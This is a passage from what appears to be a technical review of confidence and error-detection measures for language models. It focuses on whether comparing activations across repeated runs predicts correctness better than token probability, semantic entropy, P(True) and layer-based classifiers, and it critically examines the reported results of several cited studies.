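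The AUROCs are doubtful too. For Mistral, the same results list a false-alarm rate of 8.2% at the threshold where self-consistency catches 95% of the errors. A detector with those rates would have an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.918 = 0.87$, but the reported value is 0.535. For Qwen, the paper lists no false alarms, which is even harder to reconcile with the reported AUROC of 0.516.

Ding's audit is firmer evidence that most of a model's errors can be persistent. Its figures for GPT-4.1 on GPQA imply that in 37% of all cases, the majority answer was wrong and had at least 80% agreement. Agreement was lower in 23% of cases. Even if the majority answer was wrong in all of those, about 62% of the wrong majority answers would still have had at least 80% agreement.

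A model can persist in an error without having learned a falsehood from its training texts. Huang and colleagues compared five base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions post-trained as assistants. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061 on the same questions. When Mistral made a confident error on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of only 42. The model may have given a stable wrong answer because it lacked the fact and post-training made it answer confidently anyway.

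The resampling experiment compared answers rather than activations. But when sampling is the only source of variation, an error that recurs word for word has an activation similarity of 1. Dropout or added noise might still distinguish persistent errors from correct answers, though the study did not test this.

The activations of a single run contained information about correctness. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from four layers of a Mistral-7B model that had undergone extended preference training. The classifiers separated confident errors from confident correct answers with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.80. Activations can differ between right and wrong answers even if they are stable across runs for both. A stability score cannot detect this difference because it compares each answer only with repetitions of itself.

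### How persistent errors limit the AUROC

A simple model shows how much persistent errors can cost. Let $q$ be the share of errors that look as stable as correct answers, and let $A$ be the AUROC with which the score separates the remaining errors from correct answers. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. With probability $q$ the wrong answer is one of the stable ones, and the correct answer then scores higher only half the time. Otherwise it scores higher with probability $A$. In total,

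$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-q)\,A + \frac{q}{2}.$$

With $A = 0.9$ and $q = 0.68$, this is $0.32 \times 0.9 + 0.34 = 0.63$. Even a score that separated all the other errors perfectly ($A = 1$) would reach only 0.66.

| Share of stable errors $q$ | AUROC if $A = 0.9$ | AUROC if $A = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
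| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

$q$ depends on the model and the questions. If the recurring confident errors were Mistral's only persistent ones, $q$ would be about $0.68 \times 0.11 = 0.07$ and the damage would be slight. This estimate is probably too low, because errors with a probability below 0.95 can recur too. Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 suggest that $q$ is near 0.6 or higher on difficult science questions, if errors with at least 80% agreement look as stable as correct answers.

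Raising the stability threshold does not solve the problem, because it removes persistent errors and correct answers at the same rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 27 of its 40 errors are persistent. If the stability score identified all 13 other errors, removing them would lower the error rate from 40% to 31% (27 of 87). A stricter threshold would not be expected to lower it further.

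### Steady agents and correct agents

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, directly compared hidden activations between runs. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as an agent that worked in steps, each time writing a thought, choosing an action such as a search, and receiving the result. The agent attempted 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.5. These questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

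For each question, Mehta and Datta took each run's activation in layer 40 of 80, at the last token generated in step 4, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. They compared this average with the variation in the number of steps per run, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Over the 94 questions with enough data, the correlation was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16). Questions with more similar activations tended to vary less in the number of steps, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the variance. Step 4 and layer 40 were selected from 55 combinations, and the correlation remained significant after correction for that search.

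The negative correlation also appeared with Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and Phi-3-Medium (−0.36), and with Llama on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions (−0.83). These are the strongest values at the reported step, so the typical correlation is somewhat weaker.

#### Shared evidence

Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar inputs, which could make both their activations and their behaviour similar. For the Llama runs on HotpotQA, Mehta and Datta compared activation similarity with other predictors of the variation in step count:

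| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the retrieved text | −0.63 |
| Overlap in the documents retrieved | −0.40 |
| Activation similarity | −0.35 |
| Overlap in search queries | −0.24 |
| Length of the question | 0.10 |
| Length of the thought at step 3 | 0.12 |
| Number of context documents | 0.04 |

The last three correlations are not significant. The similarity of the retrieved text, measured by a simple word comparison that gives rarer words more weight, predicted steady behaviour much better than the activations did.

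When Mehta and Datta controlled for which documents the runs had retrieved, activation similarity kept a partial correlation of −0.31. Among the 28 questions with the most similar retrieved text, the correlation was −0.47. But when they controlled for the similarity of the full text across all the questions, the partial correlation was 0.09 and not significant. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.64 between activation similarity and text similarity. So in ordinary runs, activation similarity added no detectable information beyond the similarity of what the agent had read.

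A further experiment kept the first three steps fixed and inserted extra text before the fourth. One version told the agent to commit to a strategy. The other was filler of the same length, which told it to continue as normal.

| Inserted text | Activation similarity | Variation in step count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

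The filler made the activations more similar without making the behaviour steadier. Shared text alone can therefore raise a stability score. The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but the 15% reduction compared with no insertion was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither insertion improved accuracy, and accuracy tended to fall slightly on the questions where the instruction reduced variation most.

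#### Correctness

Mehta and Datta found no sign that activation similarity identified correct answers. They compared 62 questions that the agent got right in at least eight of ten runs with 21 that it consistently got wrong (at most two runs were right and at least six gave the same wrong answer). Similarity averaged 0.903 for the correct group and 0.932 for the wrong group, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.278$). For groups of this size, that p-value corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.42 or 0.58, probably 0.42 because the wrong group had the higher average. The standard error is about 0.07, so the test could have missed a weak signal.

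The labels are a more serious problem. This analysis counted an answer as correct only if it contained a matching string, and overall accuracy was 70%. In the experiment with inserted text, Mehta and Datta also accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference. Accuracy without an insertion was then 92%, and only four of 100 questions were consistently wrong. Many of the 21 "wrong" questions may therefore have had acceptable answers, in which case it isn't surprising that their activations looked like those for correct answers.

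Linear classifiers trained to predict from the activations whether an individual run was correct had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. They had little to learn from differences between runs of the same question, because the agent was right on all ten runs for 64 questions and on none for 23.

Similar activations were linked to steady behaviour by the agent on easy questions but not on hard ones, where a warning would be most useful. The correlation was −0.57 on the 50 easy questions, which ask for a yes-or-no comparison, and −0.02 on the 44 hard questions with enough data.

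### Correct answers by several routes

A stability score can also fail by marking correct answers as uncertain. An agent may look up two people's birth dates in one order on one run and in the opposite order on another, and correctly name the older person both times. Midway through, the activations would differ between runs because the agent had read a different page in each.

Mehta and Datta found only a weak, non-significant correlation (−0.13) between activation similarity and agreement on the final answer. Runs with less similar activations were no less likely to reach the same answer, as we would expect if a model can reach an answer in different ways. But the result covers both right and wrong answers, so it does not show how often models reach correct answers in different ways.

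The model of persistent errors extends to this case. If a share $p$ of correct answers looks as unstable as the errors that are not persistent, the total becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \big(A - \tfrac12\big)(1 - p - q).$$

With $A = 0.9$ and $q = 0.25$, the AUROC is 0.80 if all correct answers are stable and 0.72 if a fifth are not ($p = 0.2$). The AUROC falls below 0.5 when $p + q$ exceeds 1. Sahoo and colleagues' GSM8K counts give $p = 0.82$ and $q = 0.23$ at their threshold, which add up to 1.05.

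### What instability can still flag

These objections weaken the inference that a stable answer is correct more than the inference that an unstable answer is doubtful. Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and that 100 of its 200 errors are persistent. Suppose also that a stability score flags 90% of the other 100 errors as unstable, along with 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the persistent errors.

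| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unstable | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| Not flagged | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |

Unstable answers are almost three times as likely to be wrong as the average answer, so it makes sense to check them, but about one in eight stable answers is also wrong.

Such a score could catch some of the errors that real models make. Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers on GSM8K changed more under noise than correct ones. In Huang and colleagues' study, most wrong answers were not confident errors. The variety of meanings among sampled answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 after post-training. Disagreement between runs seems more informative when training has not made the model overconfident. This evidence supports looking for instability, but it concerns answers, so it does not show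 that activations are the best place to look.

Instability can also matter when the answers are right. An agent that needs five steps on one run and 25 on the next is expensive and hard to test. Mehta and Datta trained a monitor on activations to predict which questions would produce variable runs. Given three partial runs per question, it achieved an average AUROC of 0.81, though that figure appears to come from an easier version of the task that leaves out the middle 60% of questions. When they split all the questions at the median and used ten runs, activation similarity at layer 40 scored 0.86 for Qwen but only 0.55 for Llama.

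Mehta and Datta suggest spending extra samples, searches or human review on questions whose partial runs remain unstable. When the runs are stable, they would let an agent stop early only after a separate check of the answer.

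## Comparison with other confidence measures

Token probabilities already provide a reliability score for each answer with almost no extra computation. Comparing activations needs at least one more run, so it is worthwhile only if it separates right from wrong answers better than measures that need less computation, or adds information they lack. Neither Sahoo and colleagues nor the five studies behind most of the figures below tested this, so the evidence on the two-pass score is indirect.

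| Measure | What it reads | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy | Probabilities of the generated tokens | One run | Token probabilities |
| Answer agreement | Final answers | $K$ runs | Text |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of the answers | $K$ runs and comparisons of meaning | Text |
| Stated confidence | The model's judgment of its own answer | One run and a short follow-up | Text or token probabilities |
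| Single-pass activation measures | Activations of one run | One run, sometimes a trained classifier | Activations |
| Activation stability | Activations of several runs | $K$ runs, at least two | Activations |

### Token probability and entropy

For a one-token answer, the simplest measure is the probability $p_1$ of the most probable token. Two common alternatives are the margin over the runner-up, $p_1 - p_2$, and the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. These two can rank answers differently. Suppose a model gives "Rome" and "Milan" 0.5 each on one question, and on a second question gives "Rome" 0.5 and fifty other cities 0.01 each. The margin is larger on the second question (0.49 versus 0), which suggests more confidence, but the entropy is also larger (2.65 versus 0.69), which suggests less.

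The joint probability of an answer's tokens falls as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36, so researchers usually average the log probabilities of the tokens instead. This average still mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording.

Results vary widely between tests. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of measures based on token probabilities was 0.60 in Grünefeld and colleagues' test and 0.79 in Liu and colleagues'. Researchers should therefore compare a new measure with token probability on the same questions and model, since an AUROC from another paper could be too easy or too hard to beat.

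### Answer agreement and semantic entropy

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested a measure that works with any chatbot. They sampled five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, extracted the final answers and computed the entropy of the distribution of those answers, which they call answer instability. The prompts were 50 GSM8K problems, 50 MMLU questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They tested each prompt on four models, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs.

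All five answers agreed in 421 cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 40 of them (9.5%). In the other 99 cases it was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Errors were thus much more common when the answers disagreed, but checking for disagreement would have missed 40 of the 101 errors.

The AUROC ranged from 0.643 to 0.799. The error counts in the table follow from the published accuracies.

| Model | Errors on 130 prompts | Of these, constraint tasks | AUROC |
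|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 10 | 0.793 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 10 | 0.750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 10 | 0.799 |

Arana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low figure to its high accuracy, but the mix of tasks is at least as likely an explanation. The AUROC was 0.963 on the constraint tasks, where GPT-4o made no errors, compared with 0.680 on GSM8K and 0.656 on MMLU. On the constraint tasks, the extracted "answer" was whether the response satisfied the constraint, which is the same as whether it was correct. Anyone who can run that check can reject bad responses without an uncertainty score. The GSM8K and MMLU figures are therefore a better guide to how well agreement predicts correctness.

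The stated insensitivity to the entropy threshold is also less impressive than it sounds. Coverage stayed at 81.0% and accuracy at 90.5% for every threshold up to 0.5 because all those thresholds accept only unanimous answers. With five answers, the lowest possible entropy above zero is just above 0.5, which occurs when they split four to one. A threshold of 0.6 accepts these splits too. It raised coverage to 94.2% and lowered accuracy to 84.2%, which implies that roughly half of the majority answers in four-to-one splits were right.

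Counting identical answers works less well for free text. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups answers by meaning. Suppose a model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times. The entropy is 1.09 if each wording counts separately and 0.61 after grouping, because seven answers then agree. The language model that groups the answers usually judges whether two answers imply each other, and its mistakes carry over into the score.

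Arana and colleagues report that answer instability performs about as well as semantic entropy. But they grouped answers by exact match after standardizing their format, and they acknowledge that this makes the two measures functionally equivalent on their tasks. The result does not show how much grouping by meaning would help with free text.

They also used disagreement to decide when to ask the model again with step-by-step instructions. This raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3% while using 22.5% fewer tokens than repeating every prompt. Repeating every prompt gave 100%, which is hard to believe for models that had missed 18% to 40% of the MMLU questions. The 92.3% is also exactly what would result if all 99 repeated prompts produced correct answers. The savings are plausible, but these accuracies need replication.

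### Stated confidence

A model can also evaluate its own answer. In the P(True) method, the prompt gives the question and the model's answer and asks whether the answer is true. The probability the model assigns to "true" is the confidence score. A simpler version asks the model to write its confidence as a number, which works even when a service doesn't provide token probabilities.

With Llama-3.3-70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an AUROC of 0.68 on TruthfulQA for P(True), which takes one short extra pass. The average log-probability reached 0.51, and a method that looks for contradictions with ten sampled responses reached 0.56. The advantage of P(True) nearly vanished on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, where it reached 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the average log-probability and 0.54 for the contradiction method.

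P(True) takes little compute, so it is a baseline that a two-pass score should have to beat. However, the same weights produce both the answer and its P(True) score, so a falsehood the model has learned can affect both.

### Agreement between layers of one run

Some single-pass measures also compute cosines between activations and describe the result as stability or agreement. They compare different layers of one run, whereas activation stability compares the same layer in different runs:

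$$\text{between layers: } \cos\!\big(h^{(1)}_{\ell}, h^{(1)}_{m}\big), \qquad \text{between runs: } \cos\!\big(h^{(1)}_{\ell}, h^{(2)}_{\ell}\big).$$

The similarity of activations between layers does not determine their similarity between runs, or vice versa. If the activation is $(1,0)$ at layer 1 and $(0,1)$ at layer 2 in both runs, the similarity is 0 between layers and 1 between runs. If it is $(1,0)$ at both layers in the first run and $(0,1)$ at both in the second, the similarity is 1 between layers and 0 between runs. Good results for one measure are therefore no evidence for the other.

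In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues start from the observation that confident tokens seem to take shape in earlier layers. Their method needs no labelled answers.

1. For each generated token, compute the cosine $s^{(\ell)}$ between its activation at every layer $\ell$ and its activation at the last layer, $L$.
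2. Smooth this curve and find the layer $\tau$, from layer 10 onward, where it bends most sharply. With $s'$ and $s''$ for the first and second differences between layers, the curvature is $|s''|/(1+s'^2)^{3/2}$, apart from a tiny constant.
3. Compute a stability score for the layers up to the bend, and a convergence score for those after it:

$$\mathrm{SSS} = 1 - \mathrm{Var}\big(s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(\tau)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\big(s^{(\ell)}-s^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

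4. Average the two scores for each token, then add up the tokens' scores, weighted by how much attention the last token pays to each. The weights come from the attention head in the final layer that spreads its attention most evenly over a sample of texts.

A high total indicates confidence, although the paper calls it uncertainty.

The convergence score is simpler than it looks. Neighbouring terms in the sum cancel, and the last layer's similarity to itself is 1, so

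$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1 - s^{(\tau)}}{L-\tau}.$$

The measure does not depend on whether the curve rises smoothly after the bend. For a given similarity at the bend, it is higher when the bend comes later, which conflicts with the idea that confident tokens settle early. With 32 layers and $s^{(\tau)} = 0.6$, it is 0.03 for a bend at layer 20 and 0.10 for one at layer 28.

Bu and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models on 1,000 questions per dataset. Their method had a higher AUROC than all six alternatives for every combination of model and question-answering dataset. The table gives results for the two largest models, including results for a version of the method that averages the tokens without attention weights. The last column shows a length-adjusted entropy based on token probabilities.

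| Model | Dataset | Full method | Plain average | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | CoQA | 0.767 | 0.745 | 0.734 | 0.720 |
| Qwen-7B | NewsQA | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Qwen-7B | SQuAD | 0.719 | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.675 |
| Qwen-7B | Natural Questions | 0.784 | 0.684 | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Llama-8B | CoQA | 0.732 | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.710 |
| Llama-8B | NewsQA | 0.700 | 0.624 | 0.664 | 0.634 |
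| Llama-8B | SQuAD | 0.730 | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.684 |
| Llama-8B | Natural Questions | 0.837 | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.756 |

Without the attention weights, the method beat semantic entropy in only four of these eight cases, so much of its lead comes from the weighting. The method doesn't rescale the attention values. If they cover only the generated tokens, their total depends on how much attention goes to the answer rather than the prompt, and that amount probably increases with the answer's length. A control for length is essential because ROUGE-L, one of the tests of correctness, penalises long answers.

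The results for the two separate scores are also puzzling. For Qwen-7B on CoQA, the stability score alone had an AUROC of 0.511 and the convergence score alone 0.474, yet together they reached 0.767. Combining two scores can improve on both if their errors cancel, but such a large gain from scores near chance level would be remarkable. Bu and colleagues nevertheless describe each score as effective on its own. Until someone replicates the method with controls for length, its reported lead is weak evidence that answers are more likely to be correct when layers agree.

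Other tests of simple similarity between layers were negative, including Wang, Wei and colleagues' test with neighbouring layers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested HalluShift, which uses one minus the cosine similarity between layers at 60% and 85% of the model's depth. It scored 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench.

### A classifier on divergences between layers

*Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) compares every pair of layers in a run and trains a classifier to find the informative ones.

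They take the activation at a token that matters for the answer, such as the answer token itself or the last token. A softmax turns the activation's coordinates into positive numbers $p_\ell$ that add up to 1. This makes them formally a probability distribution, although the coordinates are not possible outcomes of anything. For each ordered pair of layers, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

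$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p_j) = \sum_k p_{i,k} \ln \frac{p_{i,k}}{p_{j,k}},$$

which is zero if the distributions are identical and depends on their order. For $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ it is 0.19 in one direction and 0.22 in the other.

A model with 32 layers yields 1,024 divergences. An optional transformation, $1-\exp(-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}})$, compresses large values. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, then learns from labelled answers to predict whether an answer is correct. Unlike a fixed average of similarities, it can treat a large divergence between one pair of layers as evidence that the answer is correct and a large divergence between another pair as evidence that it is incorrect.

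Badash and colleagues compared the classifier with ordinary probes on three models. They measured ranking with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the share of answers that are wrong, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable. The table gives the classifier's average advantage over probes in percentage points.

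| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |

The classifier did slightly worse than probes on the dataset it was trained on and slightly better on others. A plausible explanation is that the classifier is less able to learn the peculiarities of one dataset because its input is a thousand divergences rather than thousands of raw coordinates.

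Transfer was still poor in absolute terms. For Mistral, the AUPRC on HotpotQA was 72.8 after training on HotpotQA, 59.2 after training on film reviews and 53.8 after training on questions about films. On TriviaQA, however, the AUPRC was 71.2 after training on film reviews and only 55.0 after training on TriviaQA itself. This reversal is a reason to check the data before relying on the transfer figures.

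Badash and colleagues also trained their classifier on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested it on a version compressed to 4 bits. Its average AUPRC was 0.820, compared with 0.800 for probes. They report one minus the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, which was 0.370 for the classifier and 0.317 for probes. Always predicting 50% would score 0.75, so either both sets of probabilities were very poor or the table gives the error itself, in which case the probes did better. The classifier seems to have kept its ranking ability after compression, but the table does not show that its probabilities were well calibrated.

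Badash and colleagues did not compare their method with token entropy, the margin or repeated sampling, so their results do not show what it adds to measures that need no training.

### How a benchmark can inflate a detector's score

Hussain and Kantarcioglu show that some well-known benchmarks make detectors look much better than they are. Four of the six datasets they examined place candidate answers in the model's input. True and false answers often differ in wording, so a detector can appear to measure the model's uncertainty when it has only learned the wording.

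DRIFT, a classifier of changes between layers, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a set of true and false answers written by ChatGPT. The DRIFT paper also tested a text-only control, which compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer and gives rarer words more weight. This control reached 0.98. When the model generated its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62, so most of the original score evidently came from how the benchmark was built.

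They tested 22 methods on the same data with Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows a selection for three datasets.

| Measure | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Contradictions with ten samples | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Classifier on one layer, one run | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT, one run | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
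| Classifier on activation variance, ten samples | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Text-only control | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

P(True) did no better than the text-only control on TruthfulQA, one of the four affected datasets. The control scored well above chance even on HaluBench, although a figure in the same paper shows it at about 0.50.

DRIFT uses differences between layers, but a version that uses the activations from those same upper layers directly did equally well. The useful information was therefore in the activations, and explicitly comparing layers added little.

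The classifier on activation variance comes closest to a test of activation stability. It measures how much each coordinate varies over ten sampled answers and learns from labelled answers which variation matters. On HaluBench, it did worse than classifiers that use a single run, even though it had ten times as many samples. On TruthfulQA, the relationship between variation and error reversed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to popular myths that the model states confidently and with little variation. Their explanation fits what is known about persistent errors, but a classifier trained on TruthfulQA labels should have learned the reversed relationship.

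Its score of 0.78 on RAGTruth would be by far the best of any method. But according to the text, all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on that dataset, and none was significantly better than chance. Until this contradiction is resolved, the 0.78 cannot count as evidence for repeated runs.

The comparison may also be unfair to token probability and sampling. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested twelve models on HaluBench, which has exactly 250 true and 250 false answers. This suggests that the models were given answers from elsewhere rather than graded on their own. A model's token probabilities for someone else's sentence partly reflect how the model would have phrased it.

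### What repetition adds

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, address the central question, but for image classifiers. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how little the confidence changes.

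Logits are the scores, one for each label, that the softmax converts into probabilities. Let $\gamma$ be the margin between the two highest logits for the original image, and let $\Delta$ be the change in all the logits after a disturbance. Another label can win only if its logit gains at least $\gamma$ on the original winner's. Since a change of length $\|\Delta\|$ can alter the difference between two coordinates by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$, a changed prediction implies

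$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|.$$

For example, logits of 5 and 3 have a margin of 2. Changing them by −1 and +1 makes them equal, and this change has length $\sqrt2$, so the bound is exact.

A single pass already gives the margin, so repetition can help only through $\Delta$. Kalita and Singh state that if the size and direction of the shifts are independent of correctness for images with the same original logits, no score that includes consistency can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on those logits alone.

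They tested this by sorting images into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the size of the shift separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. The AUROC was above 0.5 in 37 of 84 runs, which is consistent with chance. Adding the shift and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

The consistency score did worse than the top probability for every type of model. Across 16 configurations of convolutional networks, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the top probability, a difference of −0.057 (95% confidence interval −0.073 to −0.043). The consistency score needed seven passes and took 8 to 15 times as long.

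Repeating the forward pass did help when the predicted probabilities were averaged over shifted and mirrored images, which gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single pass. Averaging reduces random error in the prediction, whereas a consistency score measures only the disagreement between passes.

Consistency also helped when noise added to the images had corrupted the confidence. Its AUROC was then 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably caused by the noise. But combining consistency with confidence raised the AUROC substantially only if the training data included labelled examples of similar noise. With training on clean images alone, the gain was 0.009.

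The top probability was worse than chance at detecting images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.37. The consistency score reached 0.83, and a measure of how far the activations before the final layer moved reached 0.91. This activation measure is the study's nearest analogue to activation stability, and its result shows that activations can be better than labels for detecting an attack. However, the activation measure did not beat the top probability at finding ordinary errors on clean images.

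#### From images to language

The inequality applies to any set of logits, including those for the next token. When an answer is one token long, activation stability adds information beyond token probability only if right and wrong answers with the same probabilities respond differently to the disturbance. They may do so, but Kalita and Singh provide a reason to test this before spending compute on the second pass.

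For longer answers, repeated sampling can estimate the total probability of all the wordings that express the same answer, which a single run does not provide. This supports comparing the sampled answers, but comparing activations would add to that only if they contained information that the sampled texts do not.

When the added noise is small, the expected similarity between two runs depends only on the input, the weights and the noise level. Repeated runs therefore measure a property that the input and weights already determine, but that isn't directly visible in the activations from one pass. A good classifier trained on single-pass activations might learn to estimate this property without a second run.

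### Cost and access

Generating ten sampled answers takes about ten times as many tokens as generating one, whether the software then compares words or activations. The computation needed for the prompt depends on what makes the runs differ. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and each answer has 50. With sampling, the software can process the prompt once and reuse the result, so ten answers require 2,500 token computations, compared with 2,050 for one. If dropout or noise also affects the prompt, the software must reprocess the prompt for every run, for a total of 20,500.

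The activations also need storage. With 28 layers, 3,584 coordinates per layer and two bytes per number, each token position takes about 0.2 megabytes. Ten answers of 200 tokens each take about 400 megabytes if the software keeps every position, or about 2 megabytes if it keeps one position per answer.

Single-pass measures take much less computing time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 0.1 seconds per prompt for the one-layer classifier and 1.2 seconds for DRIFT, once the activations were available. They estimated that checking an answer against ten samples from a 70-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt. Bu and colleagues report about one hour for a dataset, compared with 25 hours for competing methods. Those methods generated only five answers per question, so most of the 25-fold difference came from other processing and might shrink with better software.

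Limited access to a model can rule out a confidence measure regardless of how much compute it needs. Arana and colleagues note that typical hosted models expose neither token probabilities nor internal representations. Users of these models can compare answers or ask for a stated confidence, but only the provider, or someone running an open model, can compute activation stability.

### A fair test of the two-pass score

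A convincing test would start with open models that generate their own answers, with no candidate answers in the prompt unless the task is multiple choice. It would use human reviewers or a reliable automatic check to judge correctness, because if answers were scored by word overlap with a reference, a measure that only tracks answer length could appear to measure uncertainty.

Every method should then use the same samples, because otherwise a luckier set of samples could decide the comparison. With a budget of two runs, $S$ would be compared with agreement between the two answers, the average token probability over both, and one answer followed by P(True). With a larger budget, such as ten runs, the comparison would also include semantic entropy and the average layer similarity over all pairs.

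A separate condition should hold the text fixed by running one generated answer through the model twice with a stated level of noise and comparing the activations. Because the text is identical in both passes, any signal would come from the model's response to the noise. A natural baseline is the change in the answer's token probability under the same noise, which measures the effect on the output directly.

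To find out what $S$ adds, researchers can fit two models on labelled questions:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_0&:\ \text{token probability, answer length, text agreement},\\
M_1&:\ \text{the same, plus } S.
\end{aligned}$$

The main result is the difference in AUROC on new questions. A first comparison should include only token probability in $M_0$, to show the gain over the measure that needs the least compute. The full version then shows whether activations add information beyond the texts the user has already generated.

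Researchers should control separately for topic. If history questions are easier than chemistry questions and also produce more similar activations across passes, $S$ can appear to detect errors when it only separates history from chemistry. Researchers should therefore report the AUROC within each topic as well as overall. They should also train on some tasks and test on others, with the layers, noise level and threshold fixed in advance.

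Detecting a small difference in AUROC between two confidence measures takes a large sample of questions. With 1,000 questions, AUROCs near 0.75 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two methods' errors, the difference has a standard error of about 0.0095, so its 95% confidence interval extends almost 0.02 in each direction. Detecting a gain of 0.01 would take at least 3,600 questions. Researchers can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling the questions and recomputing both AUROCs. To generalise to new tasks, they must also resample the tasks.
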